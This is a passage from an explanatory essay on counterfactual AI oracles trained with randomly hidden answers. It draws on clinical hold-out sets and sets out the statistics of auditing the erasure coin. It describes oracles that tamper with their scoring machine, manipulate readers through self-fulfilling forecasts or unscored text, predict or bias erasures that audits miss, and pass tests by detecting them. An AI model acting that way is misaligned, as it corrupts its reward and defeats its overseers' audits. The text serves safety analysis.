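At an erasure rate of 1%, 10,000 questions give 100 training cases and leave 100 questions unanswered. That may be too few cases even for the small network. If the questions are spread evenly over the 26 companies, there is a 42% chance that at least one company is missing from the 100 hidden answers. Christiano doubts that a shortage of labelled cases would be fatal for a sophisticated learner, which can also learn from unlabelled data.

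A higher erasure rate makes forecasts more accurate but leaves more people without one. Medical statisticians have worked out how to make the same choice when updating clinical risk scores.

A risk score estimates a patient's chance of some illness. Doctors treat the patients with high scores and fewer of them fall ill, so a new score fitted to the results will underestimate the danger. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, study a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure and can be prevented in some cases with aspirin. In a deliberately exaggerated example from the published version, some women have a 60% risk under ordinary care, and the score prompts doctors to give them aspirin, which cuts the risk to 2%. A refitted score then gives 2%, doctors feel reassured, and the risk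 rises to perhaps 70%, which is worse than with no score.

The statisticians' remedy is a hold-out set, a random group of patients whose doctors receive no score. These patients get ordinary care, and the statisticians fit the next score only to this group's results. Patients who received a score but no treatment can't substitute for the hold-out set, just as an oracle's designers can't replace erasures with published forecasts that nobody seems to have acted on.

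To choose the size n of the hold-out set, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues minimise the total cost

k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n).

Here N is the total number of patients, k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score was fitted to n others. The statisticians estimate k₁ from past patients without scores. To estimate k₂(n), they fit scores to samples of different sizes, measure how the error shrinks as the sample grows, and convert error into cost. Their software package *OptHoldoutSize* does the calculation.

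For the pre-eclampsia score, they assume a population of 5 million with 80,000 new pregnancies a year and an update every five years, so N is 400,000. Using synthetic data that resemble the original records, they look for the hold-out set size that minimises the expected number of cases of the illness. One method gives a best size of 10,271 patients (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), with 8,172 expected cases over five years. A more flexible method gives 13,313 patients and 8,164 cases. Since about 3,000 extra patients change the expected total by only eight cases, the exact size hardly matters near the optimum. They advise erring on the large side, because the expected total can rise much faster when the set is too small.

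If the error falls in proportion to 1/n, the best size grows roughly with the square root of N. The same rule can set an oracle's erasure rate. Suppose the answers hidden in one period train the forecasts for the next, and all the questions concern companies whose profits average 6, with a variance of 4, when nobody reads the forecast. An oracle that averages the outcomes from n hidden answers then estimates the true average with a mean squared error of 4/n. If each unit of squared error adds 1 to the loss and each missing answer adds 4, the total loss for N questions is 4n + (4/n) × (N − n).

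| Erasure rate, with 10,000 questions | Hidden answers | Cost of missing answers | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 40 | 3,996 | 4,036 |
| 1% | 100 | 400 | 396 | 796 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 4,000 | 36 | 4,036 |

With a million questions, the best number of hidden answers rises only to about 1,000, a rate of 0.1%. This calculation considers only accuracy. A rate that low would also weaken the oracle's incentive to be honest, as the example of the faint preference for optimism showed, and make the coin harder to audit.

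Doctors may learn how the score behaves and apply the lesson to hold-out patients, who don't have one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues think this is not a serious concern, because a lasting change in doctors' habits becomes part of ordinary care. The problem matters more for oracles. If investors remember last year's forecast for a company and act on it when this year's is hidden, the hidden episodes no longer show a world without forecasts. If they follow the old forecast completely, profit after an erasure is 4.2 plus 0.6 times that forecast, and training on such episodes leads to a forecast of 10.5 again. Asking about the same company less often would help, as would erasing all forecasts about it for several years at a time.

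### The ethics of withholding answers

A medical trial is usually justified by real doubt about which treatment is better. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, point out that a hold-out set lacks this justification, since there would be no reason to have a score that didn't help patients. Patients in the hold-out set give up a known benefit so that later patients can have an accurate score. They may also reasonably expect their doctor to have a score, so withholding it raises a question of honesty.

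Asking for consent would solve part of the problem, but volunteers are rarely typical of all patients, and a score fitted to them may be wrong for everyone else. Chislett and colleagues also consider choosing whole hospitals or districts at random. Everyone in a district then gets the same care, but care differs between districts, and the chosen districts may not be typical.

Chislett and colleagues reach different conclusions in their two case studies. The first is a Scottish score that predicts the chance of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors weigh it alongside much other information, and a missing score is unlikely to do immediate harm, so a hold-out set may be acceptable. The second, the Epic Sepsis Model, checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They reject a hold-out set for this model, even with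 consent, because a missing alert could be fatal.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply to the general worry by arguing that never withholding scores also harms patients, because everyone then gets a score that slowly becomes less accurate. The dilemma is worst where the stakes are high, since a missing score and a wrong one are both dangerous.

To avoid deceiving users, an oracle's designers can tell them all in advance that the machine will hide 1% of answers. Letting users opt out is riskier. If executives opted out whenever their company was in trouble, that trouble would be a shared cause of the erasure and the outcome. The Scottish example supports varying the rate by question instead, so that most erasures fall where a missing answer does little harm.

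### Auditing the erasures

An auditor can use the machine's logs to check whether the coin behaves as the designers intended. The simplest check is for an arrow from A to E. The auditor picks a suspect type of answer, such as warnings of bankruptcy, and counts how many of those answers the machine hid.

At an erasure rate of 1%, 1,000 such answers should include 10 erasures on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.15. If the true rate for warnings were double that, the average would be 20, more than three standard deviations higher. An alarm set to go off at 17 or more erasures would detect the doubled rate nearly 80% of the time, and would go off by chance in about 3% of audits of a fair coin.

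Smaller departures take far more data to detect. If the rate for a suspect type of answer is higher than ε by a fraction d of ε, the auditor needs about 9 × (1 − ε) / (ε × d²) answers of that type for the difference to reach three standard deviations.

| Intended erasure rate | Answers needed if the true rate is double | Answers needed if it is a fifth higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81 | about 2,000 |
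| 1% | 891 | about 22,000 |
| 0.1% | about 9,000 | about 225,000 |

An increase of a fifth, from 1% to 1.2%, is enough to make a less accurate answer more rewarding. The honest answer that scored 0.9 when hidden had an expected reward of 0.009 at a rate of 1%. An answer that scores 0.76 has an expected reward of 0.00912 if the machine hides it 1.2% of the time. Few organisations will ever collect 22,000 bankruptcy warnings, so an audit could easily miss the difference between the two rates.

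The auditor has to choose which types of answer to suspect before looking at the erasures, because among 1,000 types with 1,000 answers each, about three would show 20 or more erasures even with a fair coin. If the erasure rate depends on the question, the auditor should compare the number of erasures with the sum of the announced rates for the questions that were asked. Otherwise the erasure rate for warnings might look suspiciously low just because people ask for them in emergencies, when the announced rate is lower.

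#### Looking for shared causes

The same method can reveal a shared cause if someone recorded it. The bank in the earlier example hid 2% of answers in calm periods and 0.5% in crises, an average of 1.7%. If the staff had announced a flat rate of 1.7%, an auditor would expect about 17 erasures in 1,000 answers from crises but would find about five, nearly three standard deviations too few.

An auditor can detect some faults only by looking at the answer and the circumstances together. The reviewers who hid forecasts of 8 in 2% of good years, and never in bad ones, kept to an overall rate of 1%, so an auditor who counts erasures only by type of forecast finds nothing wrong. But with a fair coin, 500 forecasts of 8 from bad years should include about five erasures, and the chance of finding none is 0.7%. The circumstances have to be facts settled before the toss, so the auditor can't use profit,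 which published forecasts change.

#### Looking for an oracle that predicts the toss

If the oracle can't predict the toss, its hidden and published answers should look alike. A systematic difference between them suggests that it has found a pattern in the erasures. But with 100 hidden answers, the standard error of their average is about a tenth of the answers' standard deviation, so the auditor would miss any difference much below three tenths of a standard deviation. The audit also wouldn't detect an oracle that misused its knowledge of the pattern only once in 1,000 answers.

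#### What the logs can establish

Logs can show that the coin is faulty, but they can't prove that it is isolated. Each episode has one answer and one toss, so the records don't show whether a different answer would have changed the toss. They also can't rule out an unmeasured shared cause. A pseudorandom generator whose seed the oracle knows can pass every frequency test. Even a perfect record of tosses doesn't show who opened a hidden answer.

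An experiment can settle some of the questions that the logs leave open. If the tossing device stores its raw physical noise, the auditor can replay that noise with different answers in the sealed store and check that the result stays the same. Because a single change in the result reveals a path from the answer to the erasure, the test does not need a large sample. It covers only the machine, so the auditor must separately check that no staff member can override the result.

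The erasures also let us measure how strongly an oracle affects the world, by comparing episodes with hidden answers to episodes with published ones. Chislett and colleagues note that a random hold-out set similarly shows a score's effect on patients, much as a trial would. In the 26-company experiment, publication raises profits by an average of 3.75. A sudden increase in this figure would be a reason to look more closely at the published answers, even if the coin passed every test.

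### What the trained system has learned

A fair coin and a correct diagram together determine which answers earn the highest reward in training, but not what the trained network is trying to do, if it is trying to do anything.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues bridge this gap by assuming that a deployed system still behaves as if it were maximising its training reward. In the online discussion of their paper, a critic objected that this isn't usually true, because the objective that best explains a trained system's behaviour often differs from the one used in training. One co-author accepted the point and said they should probably weaken the claim.

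The discussion of Wei Dai's post shows how such a difference could arise for an oracle. A network could learn to minimise the real distance between its answer and the recorded outcome, or it could learn to minimise the number that the scoring machine computes, in which case it would tamper with the machine if it could. Both networks would behave identically, and so get the same scores, in every training episode where tampering is impossible. Christiano replied that gradient descent doesn't optimise for tampering, and that the worry is part of the general problem of whether a network learns the intended goal, which researchers call inner alignment.

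Wei Dai first preferred the network that cares about the real distance, then noticed that it too could be dangerous, because it might reduce the distance by changing the outcome to match its answer. Designers need a network that minimises the distance while treating the outcome as beyond its influence, even when it isn't. Wei Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and doubted that training would easily produce it.

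Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle with this property consequence-blind, meaning that it ignores every connection between its choice of answer and the world it is predicting. They distinguish this from being counterfactual, which concerns the world the answer describes. A person asked which of two fictional heroes would win a fight knows the fight is imaginary, but may still choose an answer to impress friends. Similarly, an oracle could describe a world in which nobody reads its answer, but choose that answer for its effect on the people who do read it.

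The company whose lenders panic at forecasts below 1 illustrates the four combinations.

| | Ignores the effects of its answer | Takes them into account |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the unread world | Answers 6 | Can answer 6, or something close to it, in whatever form best influences readers |
| Predicts the actual world | May reach 10.5 by modelling the forecasts of a system like itself | Can choose between 10.5 and 0, and finds 0 more accurate |

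Hudson and Treutlein conclude that a counterfactual oracle is safer only to the extent that it is also consequence-blind, and they know of no way to reliably train for that property. One approach would be to remove the oracle's knowledge that it exists, but this would require either very good tools for editing a network or training data from which the oracle could never infer its own existence. They suspect that such data would be very hard to create, since even the fact that machines can make predictions might be enough of a clue.

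Training on real erasures puts some limits on an oracle that takes consequences into account. The oracle can't tell which answers will earn a score, so any manipulation that makes its forecast less accurate also lowers its score in hidden episodes, and training discourages it. Training doesn't discourage manipulation that leaves accuracy unchanged. If the oracle writes a page of explanation and the scorer checks only the profit figure, the oracle can use the rest of the page for any purpose. Restricting the output to a rounded number removes most of this freedom.

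Real erasures also weaken another of Hudson and Treutlein's worries, that an oracle may learn to base its predictions on a version of the unread world that is easy to predict. They raise it because nobody can normally check what would have happened in a counterfactual world, but after a real erasure the designers can check what happened when nobody read the answer.

Wei Dai also replied to the objection that a network might learn to optimise for later episodes because that was simplest. Dai argued that a network probably has parameters that control how far ahead it looks, and that gradient descent would keep reducing them as long as looking further lowered the current score. This is more convincing for an oracle that gives one answer per episode than for an agent that must plan over many steps. But it assumes that optimising for later episodes lowers the training score, and gradient descent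 won't correct that tendency if it never changes a hidden answer.

A very capable network might not need to encounter a self-fulfilling forecast in training to discover that such forecasts exist. A participant in another online discussion argued that it could work this out from first principles. The network considers that a hostile AI may have already taken over and filled the world with whatever text would corrupt the network, and then predicts that text. Another participant found this scenario far-fetched and thought other risks more pressing. The scenario requires the network to give a lot of weight to a strange hypothesis, and each hidden episode with an ordinary outcome would be evidence against that hypothesis.

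These differences may not appear in the logs, because all of these networks could give the same hidden answers and earn the same scores. Wei Dai suggests examining how a model works on the inside instead of relying only on its behaviour. Designers could also test copies of the network in artificial settings where a published forecast clearly changes the outcome, and see whether the copies still answer with the unread value. Failure would reveal a problem that the coin can't fix, but a network might pass only because it detected the test.
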